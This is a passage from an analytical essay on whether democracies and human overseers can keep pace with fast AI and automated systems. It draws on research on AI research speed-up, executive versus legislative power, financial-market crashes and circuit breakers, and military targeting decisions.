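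The technologist Ramez Naam presses this objection hardest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and finds that real research tasks are messier and that AI completes much shorter ones than the benchmark trend implies. The length of task that AI completes with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Naam blames benchmark design, because benchmarks include only tasks with a mechanical test of success, and most jobs don't have one.

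Adoption is uneven too. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Companies may adopt AI more slowly than individuals because they have to expect a return, find the money and change how their staff work. Legislatures therefore have more time to regulate AI's effects in workplaces than to regulate the models themselves.

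Many rules also still apply however many times the horizon doubles. A ban on rejecting job applicants for their ethnicity applies whether the software's horizon is one minute or one week. The training threshold in the AI Act goes out of date quickly because it uses a technical quantity as a stand-in for what the lawmakers care about. The number of doublings is thus a fair measure of how much a regulator has to relearn. It is a much poorer measure of how many choices have been lost in the meantime, since that depends on whether anybody can still undo what people did with the technology.

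### Asymmetric acceleration

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the gap will become far wider. They ask the reader to imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

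MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people, and institutions with fixed schedules, don't speed up along with technology, which they call *asymmetric acceleration*. If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because Kennedy would also think ten times as fast. Asymmetric acceleration has the same effect as slowing people down. In their other version of the thought experiment, technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Deliberation time stays the same, but the reversal window shrinks to a tenth. As evidence that this would have mattered, they cite Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

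The missile crisis is a vivid example but an awkward one, because its pace depended on how quickly ships could cross the Atlantic and crews could make missiles ready. Faster science would not by itself have made either happen in a tenth of the time. A century of invention in a decade would more plausibly produce crises of ordinary length that arrive ten times as often. That would still be a serious problem for a government, because ministers and committees can attend to only so many things at once, but it would not necessarily leave a president only 20 minutes to decide.

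The forecast also depends on several assumptions about AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They also estimate that the computing needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about 10-fold each year, while the stock of hardware grows 2.5-fold, so the effective number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. But if AI effort came to equal human effort, at 100 units each, a year later there would be about 104 human units and 2,500 AI units, a 13-fold increase in the total.

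The argument assumes that these trends last until AI can replace human researchers, and that much more thinking then produces much more technology. The second assumption is weaker, because ideas get harder to find and some experiments can't be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, quick in mathematics and computer science and slower in particle physics or drug development. They also accept that AI advisers could help people decide, but they expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain the bottleneck.

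### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, and let C be the capability of AI systems. Progress in A affects later progress in two ways. It can make the next discovery harder or easier to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to look for the next discovery. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

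ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(C→Ȧ) × ε(A→C) > 1

where Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves. If the sum is 0.8, for instance, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new gains by only 0.8%, so growth gradually fizzles out unless companies add more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this a rough calculation and see signs that the figure is rising. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, in which case AI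 laboratories would move much faster than the society around them.

Anthropic's reporting seemed reassuring for a while. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and risks released with the model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the company's research speed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR (2026) did a preliminary evaluation for the card with ten business days of access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

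A longer investigation has since superseded that account. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the factor was 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

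This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can double its pace with AI's help and still need more chips and staff to keep accelerating. METR acknowledges weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. Most researchers at Anthropic still used the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model made them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

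The conditions of the investigation matter as much as its result for the question of who decides. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's previous system card because METR counted unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. A legislature could therefore notice only what the company let an outside body publish. The investigation took 78 days, which is most of a doubling at the fastest of METR's rates.

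### From legislatures to executives

Even in 1962, when decisions moved at human speed, Kennedy did not consult Congress about the missiles in Cuba. He and a small circle of advisers deliberated in secret for most of a week, then he briefed congressional leaders about two hours before he announced the blockade on television. Some of them, including Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright, wanted an invasion instead, so it isn't obvious that letting Congress decide would have made the outcome safer.

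Two theorists expect this pattern to spread as life speeds up. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes *social acceleration*, in which technology, social arrangements and the pace of daily life all change faster and drive one another. The political theorist William Scheuerman worked out what this does to a constitution. Van Kersbergen summarises the reasoning in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, the outline of a research project at Aarhus University. In the classical separation of powers, legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge the past and executives deal with the present. When the future becomes hard to foresee, general rules go out of date quickly, and governments shift decisions from legislatures to executives and courts, which can act immediately.

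Van Kersbergen accepts much of this but thinks nobody has tested it properly. In Rosa's theory, three kinds of acceleration each cause the others, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Writing on the consequences for democracy has also stayed largely speculative. Van Kersbergen proposes to measure acceleration and its effects on lawmaking in eight democracies.

Nuclear weapons look like the clearest confirmation. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement removes both constitutional checks on war. Members of Congress no longer have to argue openly for killing people and then vote on it. The president also no longer needs the consent of the many soldiers who would once have had to fight, and who could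 refuse. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government and should be eliminated. She rejects speed as an excuse because she thinks people can deliberate before an emergency.

The president controlled the use of American nuclear weapons before the decision had to be fast. Truman reserved it to himself in August 1945, when bombs travelled by aeroplane and his main worry was that generals would use more of them without asking. The first intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959. Speed later became the usual defence of the president's authority, because a Soviet or Russian missile needs about half an hour to reach the United States and Congress can't assemble in that time. That defence covers only a reply to an incoming attack, since a president who wants to strike first has no such deadline. In 2016 two Democrats in Congress, Edward Markey and Ted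 Lieu, introduced a bill to require a declaration of war before a first strike. It did not pass then, nor when they reintroduced it. Congress has had decades to take back the part of the decision that isn't urgent, so its unwillingness to do so explains the president's continued authority better than missile flight times do.

AI policy supplies examples that fit Scheuerman's argument better. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, discusses the order in *The 30-Day problem* and argues that democracies can move quickly without giving up their checks, since Congress keeps its oversight and existing law still applies. This is formally true, but a committee that wants to question the use of a particular model may find that the forces have switched to a newer one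 before the hearing. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic follow the same pattern.

In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused approvals for new data centres to connect to the state's electricity grid. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so it was not due back until January 2027. Abbott acted because he could do so at once, which supports Scheuerman's thesis. But a pause is easier to reverse than a launch or a deployment. The state can lift a pause in a day, while a data centre that is already connected is very hard to remove. If the legislature takes the question up in January, Abbott's order will have kept open options that a few more months of approvals would have closed. Developers waiting in the queue lose time and money without having chosen to, but the wider choice about the grid stays with the people entitled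 to make it.

Whether an executive acts first matters less than whether the legislature still has anything to decide afterwards. A legislature may also have authorised the executive's action in advance, as when the EU's lawmakers gave the Commission the power to change their computing threshold. Enow recommends more arrangements of this sort, in which elected representatives set broad limits and expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit.

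### Companies that expand first

Private companies can also settle matters while a legislature waits, and some plan to. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call this *regulatory entrepreneurship* in a 2017 article of that name. The term covers businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan, such as the ride-hailing company Uber and the home-rental site Airbnb. They enter markets where the law is unclear or even against them, whereas an ordinary company would lobby for a change first. They then grow as fast as they can and rally their customers to lobby for them, so they may be too popular to ban by the time officials act.

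This works like the rising cancellation fee in the electricity contracts, except that politicians would lose votes instead of money. With each new customer, a ban would lose them more votes, because the city council would be taking the service away from one more person. This doesn't require machine speed. Uber took years to grow, and it only had to grow faster than councils could agree on rules.

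The first mover does not always win, either. In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal, backed by Uber and its rival Lyft, to replace the city's requirement to fingerprint drivers. Both companies stopped operating there. Austin's voters had deliberated and decided in time, but a year later the Texas legislature, a slower body with higher authority, overrode the city's rules with a statewide law, and the companies returned. The two sides disagreed about whether the city or the state was entitled to decide.

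Companies that develop AI mostly start from a better legal position than Uber did, because few places had laws against releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues describe how applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, and how hard it is to fix problems after deployment without disrupting the services that depend on them. That dependence makes it harder to object late, just as Uber's customer base did. It is also harder to see, because regulators often don't know which services run on which model, whereas a councillor could count Uber's cars.

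A company that launches a lawful product often takes nothing from anyone, because a legislature that passes no law has left people free to act. Most new products reach the market this way. This argument is less convincing when the legislature is openly working on a rule, as the EU was from 2021, because companies then know that the people entitled to decide have not finished. Every contract signed in the meantime leaves those people with fewer practical options.

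### When legislatures hurry

Legislatures can act quickly. On 20 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury asked Congress for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. Its draft ran to about three pages and excluded review by the courts. The House of Representatives voted down a revised bill on 29 September, and Congress passed a longer one on 3 October, 13 days after the request. Deliberation had visibly changed the proposal, and the final law released the money in instalments and created an oversight panel. But quick laws tend to leave much undecided, and this one gave the Treasury wide discretion over how to spend the money. Within two weeks, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks.

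Laws on AI can pass within a year when they address something specific. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and the president signed it in May 2025. California's SB 53, which Bengio and colleagues list among the early laws on transparency and incident reporting, took about nine months from introduction to the governor's signature in September 2025. Its sponsor had a head start because the arguments were familiar from his broader bill, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

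The EU can also act quickly. It took 40 months to pass the Act but eight to postpone its central part, the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it was law by the end of July 2026, days before the duties would have begun.

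## What do financial markets show about machine speed and enforced delay?

For decades, machines on financial exchanges have acted faster than the people supervising them can. Regulators have tried many ways of slowing them down, from closing the market for a day to holding each order for a third of a millisecond. Exchanges time-stamp every message, so researchers can check afterwards what effect a delay had. Two American accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show the kinds of problems these measures have to handle.

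### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and had mostly recovered by 3 p.m. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors had worried about Greek government debt all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than half its morning level.

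A fund company then began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. An earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

The algorithm sold more when trading was heavy, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers resell what they buy within seconds. They soon began selling contracts to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If such trading lifts volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume increases its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 3,600.

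| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders turn from buying to selling, and the E-mini falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then climbs |
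| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies touches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes selling, in a rising market |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The five-second pause came from a safeguard called *stop logic*. Many traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause the next. When the exchange's software detects that such a chain would move the price too far, it stops matching buyers with sellers. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and credited these new orders with the recovery. The exchange had set the rule beforehand, so nobody had to decide at 2:45 whether to pause trading.

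One success doesn't prove much, because bargain hunters might have turned up five seconds later even without the pause. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well. But it warned, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, that five seconds might be too short if a big news event were moving the market. Traders on 6 May only had to notice that prices had fallen much further than the news justified, and a computer can do that quickly.

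Other pauses that afternoon made things worse. As prices plunged, the automatic systems of many trading firms reached their own safety limits and stopped, so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much money was at risk. That was sensible for each firm, but the exchanges stayed open while staff deliberated, and with so many firms absent, some shares had almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before, some of them at a penny.

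The causes took much longer to work out. The regulators' staffs took almost five months to produce their report, and CME replied that the fund had made less than 5% of the sales. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), had already told the Senate that about 1.6 million E-mini contracts changed hands between 2 and 3 p.m.; the fund's 75,000 were just under 5% of that total. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, on 6 May 2010 and other days. He later pleaded guilty. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

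### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash involved thousands of firms, and no single one could have ended it. On 1 August 2012, the problem was inside one broker, Knight Capital, whose staff had the authority to switch off their own system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why they took 45 minutes to do so.

Knight was preparing its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to exchanges, for a new trading programme in New York. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new programme used the same switch that had once turned that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and had not tested the function again. When the market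 opened and orders reached the eighth server, the old function kept buying and selling because it could not detect that the orders were complete.

The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

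Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the retired function, but nobody treated such messages as alarms. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions piling up in an internal account. Unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they could see the surplus, but they could not tell where it came from because the account mixed positions from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged and did not show the limits. While they searched for the cause, the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function on those as well.

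The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace to their final $6.65 billion, they passed that limit within the first second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all the loss without anyone needing to understand the fault first. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A person on the loop is a much better safeguard with a rule such as "above this number, disconnect and investigate afterwards".

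Knight was also supposed to have such controls already. Since 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to set limits on their total exposure and block orders that would exceed them. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and it had fixed only that fault. Prior authorisation therefore depends on someone looking for the cases the limits miss, and a signed certificate is poor evidence that anyone has done so.

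Knight mostly risked its own capital, so this was mainly a failure of control and only to a small extent a transfer of choice. But other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

### Halting a whole market

A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops all share trading when an index falls by a set percentage. US regulators introduced it after the crash of October 1987. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by just under 10%, the first threshold at the time, so the breaker did not trigger. Regulators then tightened the rule. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500, for another 15 minutes after a 13% fall, and for the rest of the day after a 20% fall.

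A fifteen-minute trading halt gives people enough time to read the news, telephone clients and find money. The US market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 kept falling after the halt and closed 12% down, but it did not reach the second threshold, a 13% fall, on any of the four days. It is hard to say what would have happened without the halts.

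South Korea has supplied many more cases. Its circuit breaker triggers when the KOSPI, the main Korean index, falls by 8%, 15% or 20% and stays below that threshold for a minute. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which relays a report by The Rio Times, explains that during the first two steps traders may cancel orders but not add any, and that a ten-minute auction is held before normal trading resumes. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counted the halt of 7 July 2026 as the KOSPI's sixth of the year and twelfth ever. By 6 November there had been ten that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though other outlets counted eleven.

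That November halt came three minutes after the market opened, amid fears about investment in AI data centres. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that the index fell almost 9% below the previous close, barely past the threshold, and ended the day down 6%. The halt may have steadied traders, although the government also held an emergency meeting that day. By the morning of 23 November, the index had fallen another 17%. Investors had had more than two weeks to think, and many still wanted to sell. A halt can protect people from selling in haste, but its purpose is to let them decide, and they may well decide to sell, so the later fall doesn't show that the halt failed.

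Korea also has a narrower and more unusual brake, the *sidecar*, which stops only program trading, in which computers buy or sell whole baskets of shares. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) explains that if index futures fall by at least 5% for a minute, program trading stops for five minutes while other trading continues. On 7 July the sidecar tripped at 10:23 a.m., but people can also sell in a panic, and the market still fell far enough to trip the full breaker at 1:51 p.m.

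### Price bands on single shares

A circuit breaker tied to an index doesn't stop a single company's shares from dropping to a penny. US exchanges have used *limit up–limit down* since 2013 to guard against that. Software averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below that average. For large companies the band is 5% during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If sellers are stuck at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed pauses trading in the share for five minutes.

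The 15 seconds help distinguish a price drop caused by a mistake from one caused by news. When somebody types an extra zero, other traders usually buy at $95 and the price moves back into the band. If the company has announced that its main product doesn't work, nobody will pay $95, and the pause gives investors time to read the announcement.

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened in turmoil and the bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like one. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with its basket, but they couldn't while some of those shares weren't trading, and some funds fell far below the value of what they held. Each pause followed the rule, but separate safeguards on connected things can interfere with one another, as the protection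 settings on Spain's power plants had done.

### Delays too short for people

The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to stop fast traders from exploiting out-of-date prices. It is too short for a person to reconsider an order, since a blink lasts several hundred times as long.

Suppose an investor has asked IEX to buy shares at whatever the midpoint of the market is, currently $10.05. The price drops to $9.95 on another exchange. A fast trader sees this first and rushes to sell to the investor at $10.05, but the coil delays the trader's order. IEX receives other exchanges' prices without that delay, so it has already moved the investor's order to $9.95 by the time the trader's order arrives.

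The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more general remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They blame the ordinary rule that an exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Imagine ten equally fast firms. One of them, acting as a dealer, offers 1,000 shares at $10.00, and public news then makes the shares worth $10.10. The dealer tries to cancel, while the other nine try to buy. Each has one chance in ten of being first, so the dealer has a 90% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $90. If it sells 9,000 shares to ordinary investors between such events, it has to charge them an extra cent a share to break even.

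A trading firm that becomes a microsecond faster than its competitors wins every race to a trade until they buy the same equipment, and then its odds return to what they were before. Budish, Cramton and Shim studied this in the small price gaps that open between the E-mini futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from trading on one hardly changed.

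Their alternative is the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then trades them all at the single price where supply meets demand. The dealer now only has to cancel before the interval ends. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster helps a rival only if the news arrives in one particular tenth of a millisecond of the 100-millisecond interval, which happens one time in a thousand. The dealer's expected loss falls from $90 to at most 10 cents. It should usually be lower still, because if several rivals get in, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.10.

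Batch auctions bear on the claim that whoever acts first decides, because they make being first almost worthless without slowing the machines or giving anyone more time to think. In the earlier hypothetical about electricity contracts, the region could have done something similar by collecting offers for a month and then choosing among them all at once.

For years nobody could say how much the races mattered, because ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they found about one race a minute in each of the 100 largest companies' shares. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six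 firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but the researchers estimate the total at around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, and think ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

The benefit of being first goes to a few firms, though it adds only a tiny cost to each trade. Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions for ordinary trading, and Taiwan's switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to remove the advantage of speed.

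### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

China's regulators introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% soon after lunch, and it was down 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On Thursday it was down 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and it reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

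The usual explanation is a *magnet effect*. An investor who plans to sell this afternoon and sees the index down 4% may sell now in case the market closes first. Those sales push the index closer to the threshold, which gives other investors a reason to hurry. Economists had worked out this possibility in the 1990s. China's design made the effect worse because its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so investors returned from the first pause knowing that trading might stop again at any moment.

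However, Chinese investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire that Friday. The index rose about 2% on the first day without the breaker but still lost around a fifth of its value over the month. The breaker probably explains why the market closed so quickly on those two days much better than it explains the fall in prices.

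Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On the Taiwan exchange, which then let no share move more than 7% in a day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. That pattern doesn't quite fit a theory about panic. After the four American halts of March 2020, a working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect. The group's own members ran the system it was judging, but its finding is consistent with the market not reaching the second threshold.

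People can therefore feel they have less time to act if they expect a delay to shut them out. The danger is greatest when the threshold that triggers the delay is close and publicly known, and the closure would be long.

### AI in trading

The algorithms of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed instructions, but AI agents could devise their own strategies. The Bank of England has started to examine what happens when many firms use them. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.

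This risk is still a forecast. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a committee of Parliament in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would endanger the financial system. She expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a speech that June, she said trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

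The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features make agents herd. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic.

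Herding would also make existing trading pauses less effective. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because some traders looked at the same prices and decided to buy. If most traders ran agents built on one model, with much the same data, they might all keep selling after the pause. A longer halt would give people time to overrule their agents, if enough people were watching.

### Where the comparison stops

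The operator of an exchange can halt all trading on it, but not trading elsewhere. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares under its own rules, while other exchanges kept trading them. When the Seoul exchange halts trading, American funds that hold Korean shares may continue to trade, according to UA.News, and their prices can drift away from the value of those shares. Regulators addressed this problem within the United States by imposing common rules on all its exchanges. Nobody has the authority to impose common rules on every company that develops AI or every government that uses it.

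Stopping an exchange also does unusually little harm. Stock markets close every evening, so traders are already used to closures. Power grids and hospitals have no comparable routine shutdown, and outside markets, delay itself often harms people.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, which extends the time in which they can be reversed. They cancelled the trades of 6 May that were more than 60% away from earlier prices. But they chose that threshold afterwards, and an investor who had bought at a 59% discount kept the purchase while one who had bought at 61% lost it. CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance. By the time of Knight's accident, tighter rules allowed exchanges to cancel only trades about 30% or more away from the opening price, and Knight had trades that far off in just six stocks.

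Cancelling trades also requires agreement about what counts as a malfunction. Almost everybody could see that a large company's shares were not worth a penny, because they had traded at about $40 a few minutes earlier. Public decisions rarely have a recent price like that to return to. If purchasing agents committed a region to gas over a weekend, the gas suppliers would think the system had worked, and people who wanted wind farms would want it stopped. A circuit breaker can't settle that disagreement, and someone would first have to decide which number should trigger it.

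## Can people still decide when approvals take seconds or come by the thousand?

Outside finance, organisations more often rely on a person in the loop or on the loop than on an automatic halt. That person really decides only if she has time to find a reason to refuse and is free to act on it. Air-defence crews have worked to short deadlines for decades. Few of the changes that software companies review are urgent, but there are now more of them than anyone can read.

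### A minute to decide whether to fire

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Patriot tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The British Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars (FlightGlobal, 2004). The jet carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but the ministry suspected that the equipment had lost power without the crew knowing. On 2 April, a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot, according to a FlightGlobal article on Patriot's planned successor.

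The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The British board of inquiry noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them. They also had little outside information. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

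The Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war was nothing like that. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognised all nine missiles but also mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 50 alarms, of which 41 would be false. Although the software would have classified 99.9% of the sorties correctly, a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. The real error rate was much lower, but the Board counted millions of chances for a mistake across 60 batteries and so many flights.

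A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, and it puts much of the responsibility on decisions people made before the war. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were generic and much too loose for the threat Iraq posed. Prior authorisation had failed before the crew's minute to decide began, because nobody had adapted the rule to the place where the army would use it.

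The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But more control is of limited use to an operator who still has one minute to decide and the same radar picture. The Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would probably help more because a crew can check in seconds whether a target is inside one.

### Twenty seconds for a target

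In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. His article, published in +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the claims that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants, that it listed as many as 37,000 potential targets, and that officers knew it was only about 90% accurate. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said the human staff were often a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

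The army denies much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists. It adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts and cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say such tools are used only at a very preliminary stage. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then analyse the recommendations in a "target room".

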